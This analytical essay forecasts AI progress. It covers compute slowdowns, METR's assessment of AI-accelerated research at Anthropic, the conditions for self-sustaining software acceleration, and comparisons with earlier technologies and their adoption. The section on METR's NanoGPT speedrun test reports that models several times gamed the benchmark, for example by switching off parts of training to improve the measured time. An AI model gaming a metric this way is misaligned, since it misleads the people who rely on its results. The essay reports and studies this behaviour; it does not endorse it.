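The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. In this forecast, compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the earlier trend implies. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than that trend implies.

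A slowdown would delay harder milestones more, because more of the progress toward them would come after it began. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would be delayed by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 by four.

The forecast is also sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. A curve that flattens as compute rises fits the two model families slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. With that curve, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. Models had already reached that horizon by November 2026, more than a year earlier than even the seven-month trend predicted. Both versions' dates are therefore too late, though a slowdown could still delay later milestones.

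### If companies adapt, or researchers matter

A company can partly offset a slowdown by giving training a larger share of its compute. In one calculation, the paper assumes that training takes a tenth of research compute. A company that raised this to half could train with five times as much compute without buying more chips. But this would leave 44% less compute for experiments, and the company could do it only once. Epoch AI thought such shifts could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in total compute slowed.

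Progress would also take time to respond. In the model, algorithmic progress approaches its new rate at a speed proportional to the growth of experimental compute, so the adjustment takes three to five times as long when compute grows 1.4-fold a year as on the two faster paths. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If so, a slowdown in 2029 might not become obvious until 2031 or 2032.

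The most doubtful assumption is that only experimental compute limits research, so that more researchers, human or AI, make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues relax this assumption by giving human labour about two thirds of the weight in research and experimental compute one third. In their model, OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. If compute growth halves while hiring continues, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The result changes little because staff grows much more slowly than compute and because training compute still affects the time horizon directly.

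AI systems that do research could change the result more, because their numbers can grow much faster. Suppose they did all the research work, and the amount they did rose in proportion to both compute and the efficiency of algorithms. Better algorithms would then provide more researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. With the same values, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.64%, so the feedback speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Horizon growth settles at 1.64 times compute growth, compared with 0.885 in the original model. If compute grew 10% a month, time horizons would double every 4.4 months instead of every 8.2. Halving compute growth would still eventually halve horizon growth.

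If each 1% gain led to a further gain of more than 1%, progress would accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, and the proportional relationship would no longer hold. A shortage of compute for experiments might prevent this, but Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that there is a good chance the acceleration could happen anyway. The value of 0.64 is evidence against such acceleration, but it rests on estimates for human researchers at one company. AI researchers could raise it by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

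## Is AI speeding up its own development beyond what compute explains?

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thinks most of the speed-up now comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, forecasts based only on compute will underestimate progress, by an amount that depends on whether the speed-up levels off or builds on itself.

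### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the passages Zvi quotes, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

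In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The main measure left in the public version is Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results link the internal scores to the public ones, so the two indexes aren't directly comparable. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, and compares their slopes.

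The slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on these tests in the past year as in the two years before that. Overall, METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Its researchers disagreed about how to read the evidence.

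Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower, at 1.5 or more in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the one on Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

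### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

Employees told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, according to the news site KSL. Staff described early signs that this could soon change.

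METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute kept growing and contributing to progress. Running AI assistants also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Some of the speed-up at Anthropic may therefore still depend on compute, used to run AI systems that do research instead of to train models.

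### Reasons for caution

The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check. Progress in research judgment or other open-ended work may have accelerated much less.

Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like acceleration. If a normal pace was 25% faster than Anthropic's in those years, the true speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. METR's estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further by October and the index has sometimes understated improvements in real use.

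The redactions are a more serious problem because outsiders can't check the 80% estimate or see the compute data behind METR's most important finding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

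There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment despite this. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. And METR had thought this result unlikely. According to a translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, it reasoned that new improvements get harder to find and that progress has depended on growing compute, so a large acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input.

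### Why twelvefold productivity doesn't mean twelvefold progress

Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects than METR found. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

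Both figures could be roughly right. For example, if AI makes staff 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the other half, they finish the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. The half that AI doesn't speed up includes waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips.

Faster work may also be less valuable. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about speed and value separately, partly because people use AI to quickly do extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. Cunningham and colleagues put the respondents' reported gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

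People also find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

Controlled trials would be better, but they have become harder to run. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) reports some evidence of a speed-up in a later trial, but METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR believes AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but can't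 say by how much.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the related complaint that Anthropic had published almost nothing about what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain meant or how it ran the survey. Redwood Research still considers careful surveys one of the best available measures, because outsiders can't test models that companies use only internally.

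Records of what people and models did are less open to wishful thinking, though they don't measure the rate of progress either. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an April 2026 comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models. AI is clearly contributing more to research than before, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better models.

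### Why the public trend looks steady

Epoch AI's index for public models has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Epoch AI dates the earlier speed-up that came with reasoning models to April 2024. That is near the start of METR's baseline period, so the speed-up can't explain the change METR found.

Unreleased models explain part of the difference. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. But unreleased models can't explain the difference for long. If internal models kept improving at twice the public rate, their lead would grow by a year of public progress every year, and the company's releases should soon reflect that.

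The two indexes also measure different things. Anthropic's relies mainly on its own internal tests, while Epoch AI's trend follows the best public model from any company. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the overall frontier until it catches up, which would fit METR's worry about a slow baseline. OpenAI's internal index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's public one, so the evidence for a doubling so far comes from one company.

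### What happens to the compute premise

If METR is right, compute growth alone no longer predicts the pace of progress. In the decomposition Tadepalli uses, compute accounts for 54% of past growth in task length and algorithms for 46%. If the same split applied to Anthropic before October 2025, and compute has contributed at the same rate since, algorithms (including better data and training methods) would have to improve about three times as fast as before to make total progress 1.9 times as fast. Compute's share of progress would then fall to about 28%.

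A model in which progress is proportional to compute growth doesn't fit a 1.9-fold speedup well. A company whose compute grew 10% a month would have to raise that rate to about 20% a month, which is hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion on training compute.

A speed-up from AI assistance makes rapid progress more plausible than compute growth alone does, but this is a different reason from the one in the original argument. It also adds uncertainty, because the speed-up could stop once AI has taken over the work it does well.

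### When progress can accelerate by itself

Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. But new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in a condition for acceleration that would continue even if human staff and compute stopped growing:

r × m × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that a 1% rise in research effort eventually brings. If efficiency grows steadily, r equals its growth rate divided by that of research effort. m is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point of AI capability, and c is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.72).

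The product is the further percentage gain in efficiency that follows from each 1% gain, because better AI does more research.

Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for r because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They use 6.5 for c, from the relationship between compute and ECI scores. The condition then requires m to be above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

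Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% a point, compounded, which assumes that AI made staff four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8. That model scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when evidence didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineering at all. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

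With those values, r × m × c is about 0.56. For the product to reach 1, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in personal productivity in October, but they were using more capable models, for which the required gain is larger. Personal productivity also overstates the gain in research effort, because research needs chips as well as people.

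METR's finding doesn't show that the condition now holds. With a value of 0.56, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. So even feedback too weak to sustain itself can more than double the pace of algorithmic progress while other inputs keep growing as before.

### Does research need more chips?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a later stage, in which AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The condition then becomes r > 1, meaning that efficiency must grow faster than the research effort behind it.

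Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months. It measures research effort by the number of human researchers, which it finds has probably grown more slowly. It concludes that progress would probably accelerate after full automation, and that the first fully automated systems might create far more advanced ones within months.

The measure of research effort is the weak point. Companies have increased experimental compute as well as staff, so crediting all the progress to staff overstates their productivity. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3 times a year, while the combined measure of staff and experimental compute that Tadepalli cites grew 3.2 times a year. The table uses these growth rates to show how much further gain each 1% gain in efficiency produces once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

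| What research needs | If efficiency quadruples each year | If efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Researchers and compute, with experiments getting cheaper | 1.2% | 0.94% |
| Researchers and compute, with experiments costing the same | 0.40% | 0.31% |

The middle row reflects Forethought's reply to the compute objection. Better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed number of chips could support more of them. The last row applies if experiments have to stay close to the size of the largest models, a possibility Whitfill and Wu raised. The proportionality model gives labour two thirds of the weight, and its estimate of 0.64% falls between the last two rows.

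Whether progress accelerates therefore depends more on how informative small experiments are than on the exact rate of past progress. Existing data can't settle that question, but the compute bottleneck seems a strong enough objection that full automation alone is not enough reason to expect runaway progress.

Training time is another obstacle, since each new generation of models could take months to train, though Forethought expects more efficient methods to shorten those runs. Other gains may depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little compute to use them. More hopefully, they suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing, and might look for different methods if that growth stopped.

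AI could also produce a temporary spurt of progress by improving only part of the training process. Suppose training has two necessary stages that cost the same. If AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half, and further progress depends on the stage that AI can't improve. Some gains are also limited because, for example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

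In practice, the stock of chips won't be fixed, because better models bring in money to buy more. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold when Todd measured it in 2026 (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). This economic feedback is slower than software improvement, but it could relieve a compute bottleneck before the bottleneck stops progress.

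METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would prevent further progress at Anthropic within twelve months. But METR's understanding changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### What AI can do without researchers

In July 2026, METR published a more direct test of whether AI can improve AI by itself. The test compared the cost of getting the same improvement from an AI agent and from people. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two do equally well, with the agent being better value on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. The cost of AI work includes running the agent and the compute for its experiments.

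METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, to estimate how much human work each gain in speed takes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 recorded improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

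METR then gave six AI models the record-holding code from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, but that most were minor adjustments to settings. He did admire one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. Several times, models cheated with shortcuts that improved the measured time but would be useless in practice, such as switching off parts of training just before the end.

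A shortage of compute can't easily explain these results, because each training run takes less than two minutes. The models seem to have lacked good ideas, or the judgment to choose among them. But they also started from code that people had been improving for nearly two years, so the easiest gains were gone.

The test covers none of the models that Anthropic's staff were using by October. It also measures agents working alone, while most of the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came from people using AI. A researcher who gives an agent only the jobs it does cheaply could get more from it than these horizons suggest. Measuring that would require an experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI, which METR says would be very informative but hard to organise.

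## Is this different from ordinary technological change?

Training compute has grown faster than mobile phones, solar panels or computer chips ever did, but these growth rates measure different things. The size of the largest training run measures what developers put into AI, while phone sales measure how far a product has spread, and Moore's law measures how much more a product can do. When like is compared with like, AI still stands out for how quickly its price falls and the resources behind it grow, but much less for how far it has changed most people's work.

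### Growth in use

Epoch AI compared fourfold yearly growth in training compute with the peak growth rates of three earlier technologies. Mobile phone adoption doubled every year from 1980 to 1987, solar capacity grew 1.5 times a year from 2001 to 2010, and human genome sequencing grew 3.3 times a year from 2008 to 2015. Growth of 10% a month compounds to 3.14 times a year, slightly slower than genome sequencing at its peak.

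The figures for phones and solar panels cover all units in use across a market, while training compute is for a single project. Its solar equivalent would be the size of the largest solar farm. The world's stock of AI computing power is a better match for installed solar capacity. That stock roughly tripled in 2025, which is still faster than phones or solar panels spread at their peak, though not faster than genome sequencing.

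The length of the expansion is more unusual than its yearly rate. At those peak rates, phones multiplied 128-fold in seven years, solar capacity 38-fold in nine and genome sequencing about 4,300-fold in seven. Training compute for notable models grew several hundred million-fold between 2010 and 2024, partly because it started from almost nothing. Suleyman's figure for 2010 is 10¹⁴ operations, which a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete in a tenth of a second.

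### What a dollar buys

Exponential improvement is common. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes 28 fields, including electric motors and magnetic resonance imaging, in which measured performance grew exponentially at widely varying rates. Few other technologies have such measurements, so Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated their rates from patents. The study sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 fields and calculated how central each field's patents were, a measure that earlier work had linked to the speed of improvement. According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), an earlier patent-based method had produced estimates close to the measured rates in the 28 fields.

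Most of the fastest-improving fields in Magee's study were kinds of software, so software is a more demanding comparison for AI than engines or chemicals. An AI model that improves faster than an engine may only be improving at the usual rate for software.

Measured rates vary widely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives the figures for milk, isopropyl alcohol and cars, and *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) gives the one for piston engines.

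| Technology | Yearly growth in what a dollar buys | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 2% | 35 years |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 4% | 18 years |
| Piston engines, 1896–1971 | 7% | 10 years |
| Cars | 8% | 9 years |
| Chips under Moore's law | 41% | 2 years |
| AI chips since 2023 | 49% | 21 months |
| AI at a fixed level of performance | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5 months |

The last row uses Epoch AI's rough estimate of how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, for which OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens in late 2022. Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions, cost about $0.04 per million tokens, a 500-fold fall.

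Price is the fairest basis for comparison because other technologies have prices too, whereas time horizons haven't been measured for technologies such as engines. By price, AI has improved several times faster than chips, even on a logarithmic scale. But this figure measures how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, and developers can match an old model more easily than they can improve on the newest one. It also covers only a few years, early in the technology's life. DNA sequencing also went through a period of faster-than-exponential improvement, so AI is at the fast end of the historical range but is not the only technology there.

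### Why inputs make a poor comparison

Chipmakers had to keep increasing their research effort to sustain Moore's law. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the world's effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate. Anyone judging only by the number of researchers would have wrongly expected progress to accelerate dramatically.

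The historian Henry Adams made a mistake of this kind more than a century ago. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, proposed a general law of acceleration and later extended it to human thought. He concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal extraction had grown exponentially, but he couldn't infer from that how much progress each extra ton would bring or how long the growth would last.

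Training compute has the same limitation. Comparing its growth with Moore's law makes AI look more exceptional than it is, so a fair comparison would use growth in another industry's research effort or in the size of its largest projects.

### Ordinary returns, extraordinary growth

Nesov thinks AI resembles other technologies in that quality improves slowly even with large increases in resources. In most industries, larger scale lowers costs or raises quality, and producers can partly trade one for the other. People usually notice the lower costs, because quality is harder to measure. They expect the quality of most products to improve slowly, but they expected much more from AI and so mistook ordinary progress for a plateau.

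Cost data from other industries support Nesov's comparison. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, relates the cost of a unit to the total number made so far:

cost = constant × (cumulative output)^(−α)

Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−α), called the learning rate. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) cites a review in which the vast majority of learning rates were between 5% and 40%. Under the corrected scaling law for language models, each doubling of training compute cuts reducible error by about 12%. Diminishing returns of this size would be unremarkable in manufacturing, though the comparison is only an analogy, with prediction error in place of cost and training compute in place of cumulative output.

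In the data on cars, cumulative output grew 2.7% a year, so it doubled about every 26 years. Training compute growing 10% a month doubles about every seven months. A technology with an ordinary learning rate can therefore improve very quickly if its producers can keep doubling their resources that fast.

Nesov adds that this difference could persist after AI is widely adopted. Once most people own a product, its market usually grows about as fast as the economy, and the gains from larger scale become too slow to notice. Nesov expects available AI compute to keep growing fast enough to matter in the 2030s, because chips improve much faster than economies grow. Even at Nesov's slower growth rate, a factor of 1.4 per year, compute would double about every two years.

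His account fits AI's quality better than its price. If the output of AI systems grows 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the number of tokens the world's chips can produce, a learning rate of 40%, the top of the usual range, would make prices fall 2.5-fold a year. Prices have actually fallen five- to tenfold a year. Even if output grew tenfold a year, as fast as demand for tokens, prices would fall only 5.5-fold. Better methods seem to have lowered AI's prices faster than growing output alone usually does.

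That isn't unique to AI either. For cars, the fitted learning rate is an implausible 86% because costs fell while cumulative output hardly grew, so some of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. Researchers have trouble separating the effects of time and output because, when output grows at a steady rate, Wright's law also predicts a steady yearly fall in cost. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) therefore treats Wright's law and Moore's law as compatible. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that the two laws' forecasts tended to miss by similar amounts in the same direction. The records of most technologies, including AI, therefore can't show what would happen if the growth in resources stopped.

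### Why fast progress could have slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about a later part of the process. In the essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published, they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of applications and from adoption, and say that each has its own speed limits. Narayanan's keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), divides the process into four stages:

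1. Researchers improve the methods, such as language models.
2. Companies turn them into products, such as coding agents.
3. Early users learn through trial and error how to work with the products.
4. Organisations, professions and laws change to take full advantage of them.

He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software engineering. His main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came once they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the building around the assembly line. That took 40 years and also required new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws.

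Narayanan also thinks users have good reasons for caution. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so that a company can safely give it those, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. His team measured reliability by looking at consistency, robustness to small changes, the ability to recognise mistakes and the seriousness of failures. Over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. METR's data are somewhat more encouraging on consistency, since a model's repeated runs at the same task usually ended the same way.

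Fast progress in capabilities doesn't contradict any of this. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological. They say that AI has effects when people deploy it, and that deployment depends on many things besides the technology. That is hard to dispute, but their prediction that deployment will take decades could turn out to be wrong.

Their position on AI that improves itself has shifted in emphasis. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and that it wouldn't overcome obstacles outside the laboratory anyway. By July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improving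 AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the leading agents' papers.

Some leaders of AI companies also accept the distinction. Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described rapid growth in capabilities alongside slow adoption by companies. He said AI could have a much larger economic effect even if the models stopped improving. The two sides disagree mostly about how long the delay will last.

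### Has AI spread faster than computers did?

Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, object to this comparison because a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot and most people used AI only occasionally. Generative AI use accounted for 0.5–3.5% of US working hours in August 2024. They suggest that AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by hours of use.

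*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, calls the personal computer the wrong comparison and instead proposes social media, search engines and smartphones, which became popular within years. It also objects that a survey of adults misses companies that build AI into their own software. That criticism is fair, since an automated system can use a great many tokens without anyone opening a chatbot. But the proposed comparisons have a weakness, because people could take up social media without their employers having to reorganise, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganisation to be the slow part.

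AI also had a head start that electricity lacked. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares AI's spread to that of the World Wide Web, which grew quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, vast amounts of text were digital and most office work was done on computers. These conditions explain much of AI's early speed without assuming that it is a new kind of technology. They also give little reason to expect AI to spread as fast in work that still depends on buildings, machines or patients.

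The critique's deeper objection is to using electricity as a model. On this view, slow adoption reflects how institutions work and doesn't show what kind of technology they are adopting. Earlier tools helped people think and act, whereas AI could eventually do the thinking itself. Such a technology might change society more than electricity did, even if the change took just as long.

This is a reasonable point about the eventual size of the change, but it isn't relevant to the pace. Even according to the critique, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes like this depend less on technical facts than on people's views of history, including how far ahead anyone can predict and whether progress follows a lasting pattern. That seems true of the choice between electricity and smartphones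 as a model, but measurements of price and use don't depend on that choice.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI agents can write the software that connects them to a company's existing systems. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the models behind social media feeds still needed up to about a million lines of hand-written code around them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that models now write much of that kind of code, and gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which wrote about 90% of its own code.

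Narayanan accepts that AI writes most code but denies that this removes the main obstacle in software engineering. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he divides the work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for failures. If AI made the writing instant and changed nothing else, engineers would finish projects 1.5 times as fast. He says that the other two parts have instead expanded to fill the time saved, and that the number of software engineers is still growing.

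His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, suggested that new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start, without waiting for old ones to change. This seems the most plausible route to faster adoption, especially in software, where a new company needs few buildings or permits. It would help much less in medicine. Narayanan notes that clinical trials can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. AI could design better trials or find more promising drugs, but patients would still need time to respond to treatment.

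The argument that AI will speed up its own adoption is strong for some industries and weak for others. AI can directly shorten delays that come from writing software or learning to use a tool, but better models help only indirectly with delays that come from physical tests, legal responsibility or public trust.

### When AI research outgrows human research

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to differ from past technological change because of how fast it could add to the world's research effort. They define AI's research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to make the same contribution. They estimate this effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year.

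The 25 is the product of two factors. Companies' compute for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and running a model of fixed ability becomes about ten times cheaper. The second factor is based on the growth of effective training compute, which combines a 4.5-fold yearly rise in training compute with a threefold gain from algorithms. If training compute grew more slowly, at 10% a month, research effort would still grow 23.5-fold a year.

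The conversion from training compute to running costs matters more. A footnote in the paper gives a less favourable rule, derived from scaling laws, in which halving the cost of running a model takes four times the effective training compute. By that rule, tenfold growth in effective training compute cuts the cost of running a model only by a factor of 3.2, and research effort grows about eightfold a year.

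They describe AI's research effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, because AI's effort doubles every 2.6 months and people's doubles in nearly 18 years. AI's contribution could be barely noticeable for a long time and then come to dominate total research. If AI contributed 1% as much research as people and its contribution grew 25-fold a year while human research grew 4%, total research would rise 28% in the first year and nearly sixfold in the second.

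More research effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, so MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model with two kinds of diminishing returns:

growth of technology = constant × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The first exponent accounts for researchers partly duplicating each other's work when they work at the same time, and the second accounts for new ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. By this formula, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century's worth of progress in that time. Even in the conservative case, which assumes that training compute stops growing once AI matches human researchers, effort grows ten million-fold, enough to produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

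The result depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. They accept that it can't fully do so in fields such as drug development, but expect enough progress elsewhere to raise the average across fields. Researchers could reuse old data, run simulations and put enormous effort into designing the best experiments.

One of their footnotes shows how fragile this argument is. In it, they consider a world where extra researchers first take on the tasks that many people can do at once, until almost every remaining task has to wait for the result of the previous experiment. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes technology improve by about 20% a year, not far above the 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade. The 20% figure leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no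 longer clear once that is included.

Their argument is still the most serious challenge to the historical comparison, because no earlier technology could do research. Electricity, for example, helped scientists but didn't add to their number. But the argument applies only once AI can do almost all the intellectual work of research, and the rejected papers in Kapoor and colleagues' tests suggest that leading agents hadn't reached that point by late 2026.

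### Use and output in 2026

Customer spending on AI has grown faster than the use of phones or solar panels did at its peak. The leading AI companies' revenue more than tripled in 2024 and grew even faster in 2025. The comparison is imperfect, because revenue is a different measure from use and AI revenue started from a low base.

Frequent use is still limited. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global workforce survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. Even with such low rates, a small group can use AI very heavily, as programmers with coding agents do. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in September that most people had gained no tangible new goods from AI. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life"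 and thinks the full transformation could take a century.

*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a 2026 article by a scholar of technology in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes the pattern of generative AI adoption as so ordinary that it is boring. Enthusiasts experiment first, and most people wait until they can see that a tool is useful and easy to learn. The article notes an exception for employees who use AI because their managers order them to. Adoption can then move faster than it would if workers decided from their own experience of the tool.

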